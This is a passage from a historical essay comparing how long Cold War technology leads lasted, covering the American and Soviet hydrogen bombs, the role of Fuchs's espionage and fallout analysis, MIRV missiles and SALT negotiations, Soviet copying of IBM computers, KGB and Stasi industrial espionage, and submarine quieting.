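Early in 1951 Ulam suggested using a fission bomb to compress a second, separate device. Compressed fuel can burn before too much of its heat escapes. Teller proposed using the radiation from the fission bomb, instead of the shock wave, to do the compressing, and the two men described both methods in a report in March. This became known as the Teller–Ulam design. People who worked on the project disagreed about who deserved the credit. Chadwick (2026), in *The spark of the Super*, averaged their opinions and got 64 per cent for Teller and 36 for Ulam, give or take 30. Some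 gave all the credit to one man.

Bethe and Teller also disagreed about how hard the discovery had been, which affects how surprising it is that Soviet physicists made it too. Bethe called it a "stroke of genius" and thought it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course. Teller, who had more to gain from being a genius, testified in 1954 that it was neither a great achievement nor a brilliant one, and "just had to be done". (He was arguing that a more determined laboratory could have had the bomb by 1947.)

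In the Soviet Union, a group under the physicist Yakov Zeldovich worked from 1946 on its own version of the Classical Super, which it called the Tube. A second group, which included Andrei Sakharov, worked on the layered device from 1948. Soviet physicists gave up the Tube around the end of 1953, three years after American physicists had lost confidence in the Classical Super. In March and April 1954 they discovered compression by radiation, which Sakharov later called the "Third Idea". The first two were the layers and a solid fusion fuel that needed no refrigeration.

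| Stage | United States | Soviet Union | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government order to develop a hydrogen bomb | 31 January 1950 | 26 February 1950 | 1 |
| Compression by radiation as the basis of the bomb | March 1951 | March–April 1954 | about 37 |
| Two-stage test | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | 37 |

Almost all of the three-year gap in the hydrogen bomb arose because American physicists had the idea for a workable design three years earlier. The two governments ordered work on the bomb less than a month apart, whereas a late Soviet start accounted for most of the gap in the fission bomb. Each country took about 20 months to get from the idea to the test. Physicists in both countries had the idea soon after they established that the old design would not work, so much of the American lead may have come from abandoning that design sooner.

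The Soviet engineers already had the solid fuel, because the layered device used it, while the Americans had to build a refrigeration plant around their bomb. The equal times from idea to test therefore do not show that the two countries' engineers were equally fast. Goncharov argues that the work on the layered device more than made up for the three-year lag and that the Soviet Union was level with the United States by 1955, or ahead in some respects. For example, the Soviet physicists predicted the force of their two-stage bomb to within about 10 per cent, whereas American predictions in 1954 were wrong by a factor of two or more. However, Goncharov took part in the work he judges so favourably, and accurate predictions do not show that the Soviet Union had more or better weapons.

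### What Fuchs's papers did

Fuchs, the main source of the stolen fission design, also attended a secret conference on the Super at Los Alamos in April 1946. Six years later, Bethe and Teller gave the American government opposite assessments of what he could have passed on (quoted in Gorelik, 2020, *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*). Bethe wrote that the new designs were "almost exactly the opposite" of those of 1946, so Soviet physicists who followed Fuchs would waste their time. Teller replied that the 1951 invention was "a relatively slight modification of ideas generally known in 1946". He said that compression by radiation had come up at the conference, which Fuchs had attended and Bethe had not.

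Teller was right about what Fuchs knew. In March 1948 Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the Super that included an ignition system operated by radiation. Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had filed a patent for such a system in 1946. The system compressed only a small amount of fuel, meant to ignite the main cylinder. De Geer recalls in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2018) that the intelligence veteran Vladimir Barkovsky showed sketches from the patent at a 1996 conference.

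But Bethe was closer to the truth about how the papers affected Soviet designers. In 1950 they chose a simpler way of igniting the Tube and kept Fuchs's version as a backup, without doing the calculations for it. They had an essential part of the answer for six years without recognising it, and the Americans had it for five. Meanwhile, Zeldovich's group spent years working on the Tube, a bomb that could not work.

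The papers helped by spurring Soviet leaders to expand their research, an effect that neither Bethe nor Teller had considered. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, a translation reached Stalin in April 1948, and Soviet leaders took it as evidence that the United States was making great progress. In June they ordered a physics institute in Moscow to set up a second theoretical group within 48 hours, under Igor Tamm. By the autumn one of its members, Sakharov, had thought of the layered device.

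Tamm's group was not allowed to see Fuchs's papers. In March 1949 Khariton asked that Tamm be given the stolen measurements of an important fusion reaction. Two officials objected to showing the documents to "extra" people, but agreed that Tamm could have the numbers without being told where they came from. He got them on 27 April, twelve days after an American journal had published similar data.

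Fuchs's main contribution to the Soviet hydrogen bomb was probably to frighten the government into recruiting Sakharov. Without Fuchs's papers, Sakharov might have joined the work only after Truman's 1950 announcement, and the layered device would presumably have come later.

A little information may also have travelled from the Soviet Union to the United States. Arnold Kramish, who handled intelligence for the American Atomic Energy Commission, told De Geer that he had given Ulam a report on Soviet experiments in compressing fusion materials with magnetic fields shortly before Ulam's breakthrough. Kramish believed that the report prompted Ulam's idea, but this account rests on his recollection, and Ulam was already working on better ways to compress fission bombs.

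### Whether the fallout gave the secret away

Hirsch and Mathews proposed that the Soviet Union learned the secret of the hydrogen bomb from the debris of the Mike test. Strong compression crowds the neutrons in an explosion together, and uranium that absorbs many of them turns into unusual heavy elements. Scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in the debris. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that capable physicists could have inferred the compression, which he called the "key to the whole business", from such traces. He also thought three years was about the right time for Soviet scientists to study the debris and build a bomb.

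Bethe's theory about the Soviet Union was plausible. Vannevar Bush had urged the Secretary of State to postpone the Mike test, and he later testified that he was sure the test had helped the Soviet Union. Bethe said that British scientists had told him in 1960 that they found the secret in debris the Americans had given them from the Soviet test of 1955. But he admitted that he could not prove his theory.

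A Soviet report that became public later, *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955), is strong evidence against it. The report describes the first comprehensive Soviet study of radioactive dust from the atmosphere, carried out between March and June 1954. Soviet scientists had collected some of Mike's debris only in March 1953, when its radioactivity was already faint. They measured about half a microcurie, a hundredth of what they considered necessary for a thorough isotope analysis.

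Conditions in 1954 were not much better. Aircraft with special filters flew some 390,000 kilometres, but the clouds were about a hundred times weaker than expected. Flights over China collected more than flights over the Soviet Union. The scientists correctly concluded that the American bombs had involved fusion, but wrongly concluded that they were similar to the layered device of August 1953. They signed their report in February 1955, almost a year after their colleagues had thought of the two-stage design. Since they missed that design in fresh debris when the Soviet project already knew what to look for, they are very unlikely to have found it earlier in Mike's faint remains.

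The theory also has a problem in principle. *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 1991) argues that evidence of very dense neutrons would not by itself have led a competent scientist to the design. So Soviet scientists learned from the fallout that the Americans were exploding fusion bombs, but probably not how the bombs worked.

### Where the Third Idea came from

Wellerstein and Geist think that the Soviet two-stage design grew out of the layered device, the Sloika. The designers' chief problem was that ordinary explosives could not compress the layers enough, and an obvious remedy was a stronger explosive. Sakharov had mentioned using an extra plutonium charge to do this in January 1949, two years before Ulam's suggestion. On 14 January 1954, he and Zeldovich sent Khariton a memo whose title proposed using an atomic bomb to compress the layered device. Their sketch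 shows a box with a bomb at one end and an object marked with the Russian initial for Sloika at the other.

This is good evidence for the origin of the two-stage arrangement, but it does not explain where the idea of using radiation for the compression came from. Goncharov shows that the memo relied on hot gas from the fission bomb for compression, and that Sakharov and Zeldovich deliberately ignored the earlier period when radiation carries most of the energy. They, or someone near them, corrected this within about three months, and no known document records how.

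Goncharov argues that the Bravo test on 1 March 1954 convinced Soviet physicists that an effective design existed. They had just abandoned the Tube, and they knew that the layered device could not be made that powerful, so only a two-stage design was left. Gorelik, a historian and biographer of Sakharov, objects in *The Riddle of the Third Idea* (Scientific American) that there is no evidence that anyone in the Soviet project noticed in 1954 how much more powerful the American bombs were.

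The fallout report weakens that objection. Viktor Davidenko, who had been pressing his colleagues to consider two-stage designs since 1952, assumed that Mike had a yield of 17 megatons when he estimated how much debris to expect. The planners of the 1954 flights relied on his work. His figure was too high, but it made Mike more than forty times as powerful as the layered device. At least one person central to the search apparently knew about this difference in power before Bravo.

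Gorelik believes that Sakharov thought of using radiation and that Zeldovich then recognised the idea from Fuchs's report, which Zeldovich had read in 1948 but Sakharov had not. This would explain why Sakharov remembered several people having the idea at once. Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer, suspects that a spy supplied a hint in 1954. Lev Feoktistov, who worked under Zeldovich, also found the idea's sudden appearance suspicious, although he said that no drawings or accurate data had come from abroad.

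Nobody has produced a document that supports a second leak. Wellerstein and Geist add that Soviet scientists remained unsure whether the American bombs worked on the same principle even after they had their own, which would be odd if a spy had told them. They also argue that if there had been a spy, the security services would gladly have used that to take credit away from Sakharov once he became a dissident. The best explanation is that Soviet physicists worked out the design themselves, knowing from the American tests that some solution existed. But Zeldovich had read Fuchs's papers, and we can't rule out that he remembered something useful in them.

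### Britain, China and France

The next three countries to build hydrogen bombs did not arrive in the order in which they had built atomic ones.

| Country | First fission test | First two-stage fusion test at full scale | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 88 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 75 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 61 |
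| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 102 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 32 |

France was 56 months ahead of China with the fission bomb but 14 months behind with the hydrogen bomb. The French physicists knew that four other countries had succeeded, but they still took longer than the Americans, who had started without knowing whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. Bethe noted that France at first collected fallout only on the ground, and that the United States gave it none. He called the Chinese success "a puzzle to which I have no solution".

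The Chinese interval also depends on which test is counted as the first hydrogen bomb. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, dates it to 28 December 1966, which makes the interval 26 months. Peking University describes that test as a precursor and the airdrop of 17 June 1967 as the first full-power test. China was ahead of France by either date.

Part of the answer to Bethe's puzzle may be that China started work on the hydrogen bomb before it had tested an atomic bomb. According to Peking University, the physicist Yu Min led a team of more than 30 young researchers who spent four years on the basic problems and preliminary models before the 1966 test. They must therefore have begun by the end of 1962, almost two years before China's first fission explosion, so counting from that explosion understates how long the work took.

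## Multiple-warhead missiles: the longest of the six leads and what it brought

The longest gap in Bostrom's table is the 60 months between American and Soviet MIRVs. The United States used those years to multiply its warheads without adding missiles. The Soviet Union then put MIRVs on larger missiles, which could carry more warheads. By the late 1970s many Americans believed that MIRVs, an American invention, had made their land-based missiles vulnerable to a surprise attack.

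### What a MIRV needs

A MIRVed missile carries its warheads on a small powered stage called the bus. After the main engines burn out, the bus uses low-thrust rockets to turn and change speed, releases a warhead on a path to the first target, and adjusts its course for the next. Each warhead coasts after release, so an error of a tenth of a metre per second at that point can move the impact by a few hundred metres. The bus therefore needs precise guidance and a light onboard computer, and the warheads must be small enough for several to fit. Time's *Fast Bus to Russia*, written while the weapon was in development, credits the miniaturisation of guidance systems, computers and warheads for making it possible.

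Soviet designers were behind in both small warheads and onboard computers. The heavy R-36 missile originally carried one enormous warhead. Fitting it with MIRVs meant raising its launch weight from 184 tonnes to 211 and its payload from 5.8 tonnes to 8.8, according to a chapter by the Russian nuclear arms specialists Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin in the Stimson Center's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*. The first Soviet missiles with MIRVs also belonged to the first Soviet generation with onboard digital computers, according to a table in *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the American decision.

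An older arrangement, which scatters a cluster of warheads around a single target, helps show how much the warheads mattered, because it needs small warheads but no bus. The United States put such clusters on submarine missiles in 1964 and the Soviet Union in 1974, a longer gap than for MIRVs. The Soviet lag in MIRVs was also longer for submarine missiles, which had less lifting power to spare, than for land-based ones.

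| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Gap in years (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MIRV flight test | August 1968 | Summer 1973 | 5 |
| First MIRVed ICBMs in service | June 1970 | 1974 or 1975 | 4–5 |
| First MIRVed submarine missiles in service | March 1971 | 1977 or 1978 | 6–7 |
| 1,650 MIRV warheads on ICBMs | June 1975 | 1976–77 | 1–2 |

Bostrom's 60 months may be too long. The United States had ten Minuteman IIIs ready for use in June 1970. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) reconstructs the Soviet force year by year from a Soviet official's papers and finds ten MIRVed missiles in 1974. On these dates, the gap was at most 54 months and could have been slightly shorter than the 49 months for the fission bomb.

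American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have MIRVs were wrong in both directions. Intelligence analysts first expected them in 1971. Before the 1973 tests, officials had come to think the Soviet Union was still five years away, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*. Even after the tests, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger did not expect the Soviet Union to finish developing the technology before 1976.

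### Why the United States built them

The usual explanation for why the United States developed multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) is that it needed more warheads to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. The Soviet Union was building a defense system in the 1960s, and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, argued that MIRVs could defeat any such system. He wanted to show that an American system would also be a waste of money.

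But the idea was older than the evidence about Moscow's defences. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told the Senate in 1968 that planners in 1961 and 1962 had found more targets than they had Minuteman missiles, and that MIRVs began as a way to cover them. In 1967 another official, Paul Nitze, compared ten 50-kiloton warheads with one of ten megatons. Together, the small ones had a twentieth of the large one's explosive force, yet they could destroy ten times as many airfields and up to 1.7 times as many hardened silos.

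MIRVs were also cheap. McNamara had capped the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles, and the Air Force wanted more. Putting three warheads on each of 550 missiles added 1,100 warheads without any new silos. Melvin Laird, who became defence secretary in 1969, later called MIRVs a "relatively low-cost means" of modernising the force, in an essay quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016). He said he saw no other feasible response to the Soviet build-up because Congress was hostile to defence spending.

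Herbert York, a physicist who had held Foster's job, argued in 1972 that technical momentum made MIRVs almost unstoppable. Several projects had led towards the bus, including a rocket stage for releasing several satellites, so blocking one would have left the others. *The Origin of MIRV* rejects this argument. Soviet engineers had shown a similar ability with early Venus probes, which released a second craft from orbit, but they did not build MIRVs for years. American officials had explicitly asked for the weapon.

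The armed services did not provide much early momentum either. Strategic Air Command disliked giving up large warheads for small ones, and naval officers feared for their shipbuilding budget. Pentagon civilians had to press both services, and won over the Air Force partly by agreeing to fund a new multi-megaton warhead, according to the American chapter of the Stimson Center book. Momentum better explains why the programme continued after its original justifications had weakened. A 1972 treaty restricted each country to two small missile-defence sites, but the United States went on deploying MIRVs.

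### What the 1972 agreement left out

The United States and the Soviet Union signed that treaty together with a five-year agreement on offensive missiles, the first result of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The agreement limited missile launchers, allowing the Soviet Union about 1,600 on land and the United States 1,054, but it did not limit warheads.

A ban on MIRVs would have been easiest before either side finished testing. Radar and satellites could observe test flights, but after a successful series nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. According to the House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments, 113 members of the House of Representatives backed resolutions for a moratorium in 1969. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, proposed that both countries stop where they were. *Diverting the Arms Race into the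 Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) shows from American records that President Nixon forbade Smith to present the idea to the Soviet side.

In April 1970 the two governments offered bans that did not fit together.

| Activity | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors on each other's territory | Required | Not allowed |

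The United States had almost finished its tests and wanted to stay free to make MIRVs for later use, while the Soviet Union had not started testing and wanted to stay free to do so and close the gap in knowledge. Kieninger concludes that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, added the demand for inspectors so that Moscow would refuse. A member of the American delegation told WGBH that Washington would not even let the negotiators add a ban on production.

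It is less clear that a serious American offer would have succeeded. The same delegate said that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have accepted a test ban, though the ban would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind in a weapon the United States had tested. William Hyland, a Kissinger aide who called the refusal to ban MIRVs "a truly fateful decision", doubted that Nixon could have persuaded the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV ban and strict limits on missile defence.

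By the White House's figures, the United States had about 5,900 warheads on its long-range missiles in June 1972, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. Kissinger told senators that the American advantage would last through the five years of the agreement even if Soviet MIRVs appeared. The administration's own *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) had warned that critics would say the Soviets "can catch up to us in MIRV", while the United States could not catch up in missile numbers.

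The lead gave the United States little bargaining power. In May 1973 Kissinger asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept the ones it had deployed. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger admitted in private that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In March 1974 Brezhnev also rejected a ceiling that favoured the United States. That November the two governments provisionally agreed on a limit of 1,320 MIRVed missiles each, although the Soviet Union had only about ten in service.

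A few days later, Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) points out that he had warned Nixon about the danger to American missiles in a July 1970 memo. He had apparently foreseen the danger but misjudged how soon it would come. He later wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the administration had doubted Soviet missiles would become accurate enough "in the foreseeable future".

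### Two warheads for every silo

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. If every missile has one warhead, the attacker must use its whole force to destroy 500 missiles, and the other side still has 500. If every missile has ten warheads, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve. Either side could do this, so each has a reason to fire first in a crisis. The largest Soviet missiles were especially tempting targets because two warheads could destroy a missile carrying eight or ten.

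Soviet missiles had grown large partly because Soviet warheads were heavy, and once the warheads shrank, the missiles had room for more of them. The three new Soviet types carried four, six and eight warheads, and later versions of the largest carried ten. The American land-based force levelled off at about 2,150 warheads, with three on each of 550 missiles and one on each of another 504. By 1978–79, Podvig writes, the Soviet Union had more than 3,000 warheads on almost 500 MIRVed missiles. In 1969, American arms control officials had predicted that the Soviet Union could have 3,200 accurate warheads on 400 missiles by 1978.

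They were nearly right about the number, but wrong about the accuracy.

### The window of vulnerability

By the late 1970s American analysts often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs with only 210 of its own. Two warheads for each of 1,054 silos make 2,108 warheads, which about 210 missiles could carry at ten each. The United States would not have its next land-based missile, the MX, until the middle or late 1980s, and people called the years until then the "window of vulnerability".

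They worried about the president's choices after a Soviet attack, though few of them expected one out of the blue. The surviving American submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos reliably, so the president might have to attack Soviet cities, knowing that the Soviet Union could still destroy American ones. They thought he might do nothing instead, and that Soviet leaders who foresaw this could take more risks around the world. Lambeth (1975), in *The Evolving Soviet Strategic Threat*, had already suggested that the Soviet Union could disarm the Minuteman force and hold back a large reserve to coerce the United States during a war.

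The claim depended heavily on accuracy. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the target within which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance *r*, the silo's chance of surviving one warhead is ½ raised to the power (*r*/CEP)². American intelligence estimated that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s had a CEP of 220 to 280 metres, but Soviet test records show about 400 metres. The table uses 250 metres for the American estimate, sets *r* at about 320 metres so that two warheads per silo would destroy 90 per cent of silos at that accuracy, and varies only the CEP.

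| CEP | Silos destroyed by one warhead each | Silos destroyed by two each | Survivors out of 1,054 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 metres (American estimate) | 68% | 90% | about 105 |
| 400 metres (Soviet tests) | 36% | 59% | about 430 |

Even the second row is too favorable to the attacker, because it assumes that every missile works and that no explosion disturbs the warheads arriving after it. Neither country could test its missiles over the North Pole, the route they would take in a war. Schlesinger doubted that test results predicted even American accuracy there, according to the OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*. By Podvig's fuller calculation, which includes the power of the warheads and the real mix of Soviet missiles, the Soviet force took until 1991 to barely reach the capability that American intelligence had reported a decade earlier.

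Even with more accurate missiles, the Soviet Union would have had no way to find and destroy all the American submarines at once. The submarines carried more than 5,000 MIRV warheads during the 1970s. Some Pentagon studies estimated that they would hold 70 to 85 per cent of the American warheads that survived a Soviet attack in the mid-1980s. The CIA estimated in 1980 that submarines and bombers could each destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy's value without help from ICBMs. Potter (1977) criticised arguments from exchange ratios because they counted how many silos a missile could destroy but ignored the rest of the forces on each side.

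Submarines also gave the president more options than the pessimists claimed. Their missiles were poor weapons against hardened silos, as the pessimists said, but could destroy airfields, ports and army bases. William Perry, a former Pentagon research chief, told senators in 1981 that much of an American response would be aimed at such targets even if the ICBMs were gone. To risk an attack, a Soviet leader would have had to be extraordinarily confident that an American president would not use thousands of surviving warheads.

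The Soviet Union was arguably more exposed, because it kept more of its nuclear force on land. In 1979 about 40 per cent of its silos had little protection. Podvig estimates that only about 300 of its roughly 1,400 ICBMs would have survived an American first strike. That is about 40 per cent fewer than American intelligence believed would survive.

The fear nevertheless helped to win support for the MX and for Trident II, a submarine missile accurate enough to attack silos. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos, whose supposed vulnerability had been a main argument for building the missile. In 2010 the United States decided to return every Minuteman III to a single warhead. The Pentagon's aim was to reduce "the incentives for either side to strike first",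 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*.

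## Technologies in which the follower stayed behind for decades

The longest lead in Bostrom's table lasted about five years. The table leaves out computers, quiet submarines and stealth aircraft, in which the United States led by a decade or more, and the crewed Moon landing, which the Soviet Union never achieved. Adding these cases makes the typical lead look longer. It also makes theft look less useful, since Soviet spies collected a great deal in some of the fields where their country stayed furthest behind.

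### Gaps with no end date

Two American astronauts landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. The Soviet Union had built a giant rocket, the N1, to send cosmonauts there, but all four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed, and the government later gave up. No other country has landed a person on the Moon. The gap had lasted 269 months (over 22 years) when the Soviet Union broke up, and it has now passed 57 years.

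A list of finished gaps leaves out technologies in which the follower has not yet caught up, which biases its average downwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that six technologies have true gaps of 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 40 years, and that a historian looks at each one 15 years after the leader's success. The four gaps that have closed average just under 5 years, but the true mean of all six is about 13. Counting the two open gaps as 15 years each raises the estimate to about 8, which is still too low because both gaps will last longer than that. Medical researchers have the same problem when estimating survival times if some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The median is less affected, because calculating it only requires knowing that the open gaps are longer than the middle ones.

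Adding the Moon landing to Bostrom's six races has this effect:

| Treatment of the Moon landing | Mean gap in months | Median gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 26 | 20 |
| Counted up to December 1991 | 60 | 36 |
| Counted up to December 2026 | 120 | 36 |

The mean is nearly meaningless because it depends almost entirely on when one stops counting. The median of 36 months is more stable, but adding a single case because its gap is long also biases the sample. Some other space races would lower the figure and others would raise it. The first American spacewalk came 11 weeks after the first Soviet one, and the first American space station came two years after its Soviet counterpart. The first American woman flew in space twenty years after Valentina Tereshkova. Even the Moon gap shrinks to 14 months if the milestone is returning lunar rock, which a Soviet robot did in September 1970.

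The Moon landing is also a poor guide to military technology because coming second was worth little. An atomic bomb protects the second country to build one almost as well as the first, so the Soviet Union had a strong reason to finish its own. Cases in which the follower kept trying for decades are better evidence of how long a lead can last.

### Copying IBM

The Soviet Union stayed behind the United States in computers for decades. In April 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of machines of different sizes that could run the same programs. Later in the decade the Soviet Union and its East European allies decided to build a family on the same pattern, under the name Ryad ("series"). According to a CIA report, they chose the 360 because IBM had successfully mass-produced it and Soviet planners hoped to use its programs.

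The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) describes the decision to copy IBM's machines as low-risk, since it avoided much of the cost of designing the machines and most of the cost of writing software. But according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), the Soviet Union and its allies made only 10 to 15 per cent of the Ryads they had expected to make between 1971 and 1975. The first Soviet models reached customers seven to eight years after the IBM machines they imitated, and the second family, modelled on IBM's System/370, lagged by the same amount.

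The 1985 report estimates the American lead in each field from the dates when customers first received equivalent civilian products.

| Field | American lead at the end of 1984 (years) |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| Small 16-bit computers | 4–6 |
| Mainframes | 7–8 |
| Magnetic disks | about 10 |
| Supercomputers | more than 8, and still open |

These figures understate the Soviet lag, because a first delivery may be followed by very few others. The American company DEC had almost 100,000 of its PDP-11 computers installed by the end of 1981. Soviet officials hoped to make 1,000 machines a year in the series that included their PDP-11 copies. CIA analysts thought that counting quantity and quality would add several years to most of the gaps. They were working from catalogues, exhibitions and a few informants, so they could have missed something, but Roald Sagdeev,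 who had advised Mikhail Gorbachev on science, was more pessimistic than they were. According to Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier*, Sagdeev wrote in 1994 that the lag in computers and microelectronics was 15 years.

Copying worked better for the atomic bomb because an old bomb can still destroy a city after newer ones appear. The Soviet copy of 1949 was as dangerous as the American original of 1945. A computer, however, loses most of its value when a better one appears, and System/370 was already on sale when the first Ryads arrived. A copier that needs seven years to reproduce each machine, and starts on the day it goes on sale, will always be seven years behind. The Soviet Union reproduced one IBM family after another but got no closer to IBM's newest machines.

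A country that copies another's computers can catch up only by designing the next machine itself, and the Ryad decision made that harder. CIA analysts pointed out that it committed the Soviet Union and its allies to staying compatible with IBM's designs, and they expected the lag to grow. Original design did not guarantee success either. Soviet engineers developed the Elbrus, a powerful computer meant to have up to ten processors, but nearly all the ones a CIA informant knew of had only one processor.

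The 1985 report attributes much of the lag to how Soviet industry worked. Design institutes were separate from factories, which sometimes couldn't make a product until it was redesigned. Managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new product. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had already done. Low output was also a handicap, because American chip makers found their worst manufacturing faults by making chips in enormous numbers. The Soviet Union probably made between a hundredth and a thousandth as many microprocessors as the non-communist world.

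None of this stopped the Soviet armed forces from getting computers for their most important projects. The CIA thought the military had enough for those, and expected the shortages to affect civilian industry and Soviet allies.

### Export controls and the Farewell documents

Western governments worked to keep such gaps open. From the late 1940s they restricted sales to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes how its list of controlled goods grew from weapons to civilian products that might have military uses. In March 1974 President Nixon approved a policy that let American companies sell somewhat more powerful computers than before, but not the largest ones, and tightened limits on selling the technology for making computers. Gus Weiss, who ran the study behind this policy, reasoned that the Soviet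 Union would spend its scarce foreign currency on the biggest computers, which were also the most useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes.

The Soviet government had already prepared another way to get the technology. In 1970 it set up Directorate T, a part of the KGB that collected Western science through a network of officers abroad known as Line X. American officials suspected something of the kind but had only anecdotes, such as one about a Soviet visitor to Boeing who put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. They got proof in 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated the stolen material, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents, which France passed on to the United States under his code name, Farewell. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers and showed that Line X had obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what Soviet institutions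 had asked it for since 1970.

Despite this impressive rate of theft, the CIA reported in 1985 that the United States led in every field of general-purpose computing and would probably pull further ahead. Line X could meet a large share of its requests without closing the gap, because the lead depended on what Soviet factories could do with what it stole. The lag would presumably have been longer without Line X, though no one has measured by how much.

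A factory in Yerevan, the capital of Soviet Armenia, illustrates the difficulty. The Soviet Union bought it complete from a Japanese company, along with enough documentation to build more like it. The factory made plated-wire memory, which stores data on wires with a thin magnetic coating. The Japanese company handed it over in December 1976, the same year that the company itself stopped making plated-wire memory. The factory could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 per cent of its capacity for that period. The CIA report attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment.

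In January 1982 Weiss proposed to the head of the CIA that the United States also use the Farewell documents to supply Line X with the products on its list, altered so that they would fail later. By his account, faulty chips got into Soviet military equipment and faulty turbines onto a gas pipeline. His verdict of "great success" needs some caution because he was judging his own idea. He had a stronger argument that even if the KGB found out, it would have to doubt everything it had stolen. Similar doubts had already led Soviet bomb designers to spend time checking Fuchs's reports. NATO countries then expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, which ended most of Line X's work in Europe.

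### What East German spies were worth

East Germany is the only communist country for which economists have estimated the value of industrial espionage. Its security ministry, the Stasi, kept a database of the material its informants sent from abroad, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. It covers 1970 to 1989 and lists 189,725 items, with the date, the source's code name and keywords for each. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign 151,627 items to 16 sectors, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020).

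They compared these with each sector's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If espionage worked, East German productivity should have gained on West German productivity in the sectors where more information had recently arrived. The comparison allowed for research spending in both countries and for how far behind each sector had started.

This pattern could mislead if the Stasi sent spies wherever East German industry was about to improve. The researchers therefore made two separate estimates, one from informants already in place at the start and one from sudden losses of informants, which had little to do with an industry's prospects. Both gave somewhat larger effects than the main method. The researchers also checked whether the stolen information predicted West Germany's productivity gap with other developed countries and, as expected,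 it did not.

In the published version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) conclude that East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 per cent lower in 1989 without the spying, so spying left it about 15 per cent higher. If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, that gain equals around seven years of growth, though it took two decades of espionage to achieve.

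The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 2017 draft estimated that without espionage the average gap would have been only 6.3 percentage points wider than the actual 189 per cent. It found a much bigger effect in electronics, the Stasi's favourite target, where espionage narrowed the gap from an estimated 562 per cent to 416 per cent but still left the sector far behind.

Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality items. It was larger in sectors that were already close to the West German level, which fits the idea that a factory needs skill of its own before it can use stolen plans. Sectors that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents, which suggests that they did less research themselves. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, calls espionage "a way to keep up", but "not a strategy to become a world leader". The historian Kristie Macrakis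 goes further and judges the Stasi's technical espionage a failure in the end, because secrecy prevented the open exchange that research needs. The productivity figures make that too harsh, because East Germany fell behind more slowly than it would have without the espionage, which took only a few hundred intelligence staff and their informants.

The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* lists reasons why the result may not apply to other times and places: East Germany had a planned economy and was under an embargo, and spying has changed a good deal since.

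### Quiet submarines

The Soviet Union took about two decades to catch up with the United States in making submarines quiet. A submarine's machinery vibrates, and its propeller can form bubbles that collapse noisily. The navy with quieter submarines usually hears the other side first and can follow its missile submarines undetected. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000) calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the "Happy Time" of American anti-submarine warfare, and the following decade one of "Acoustic Parity".

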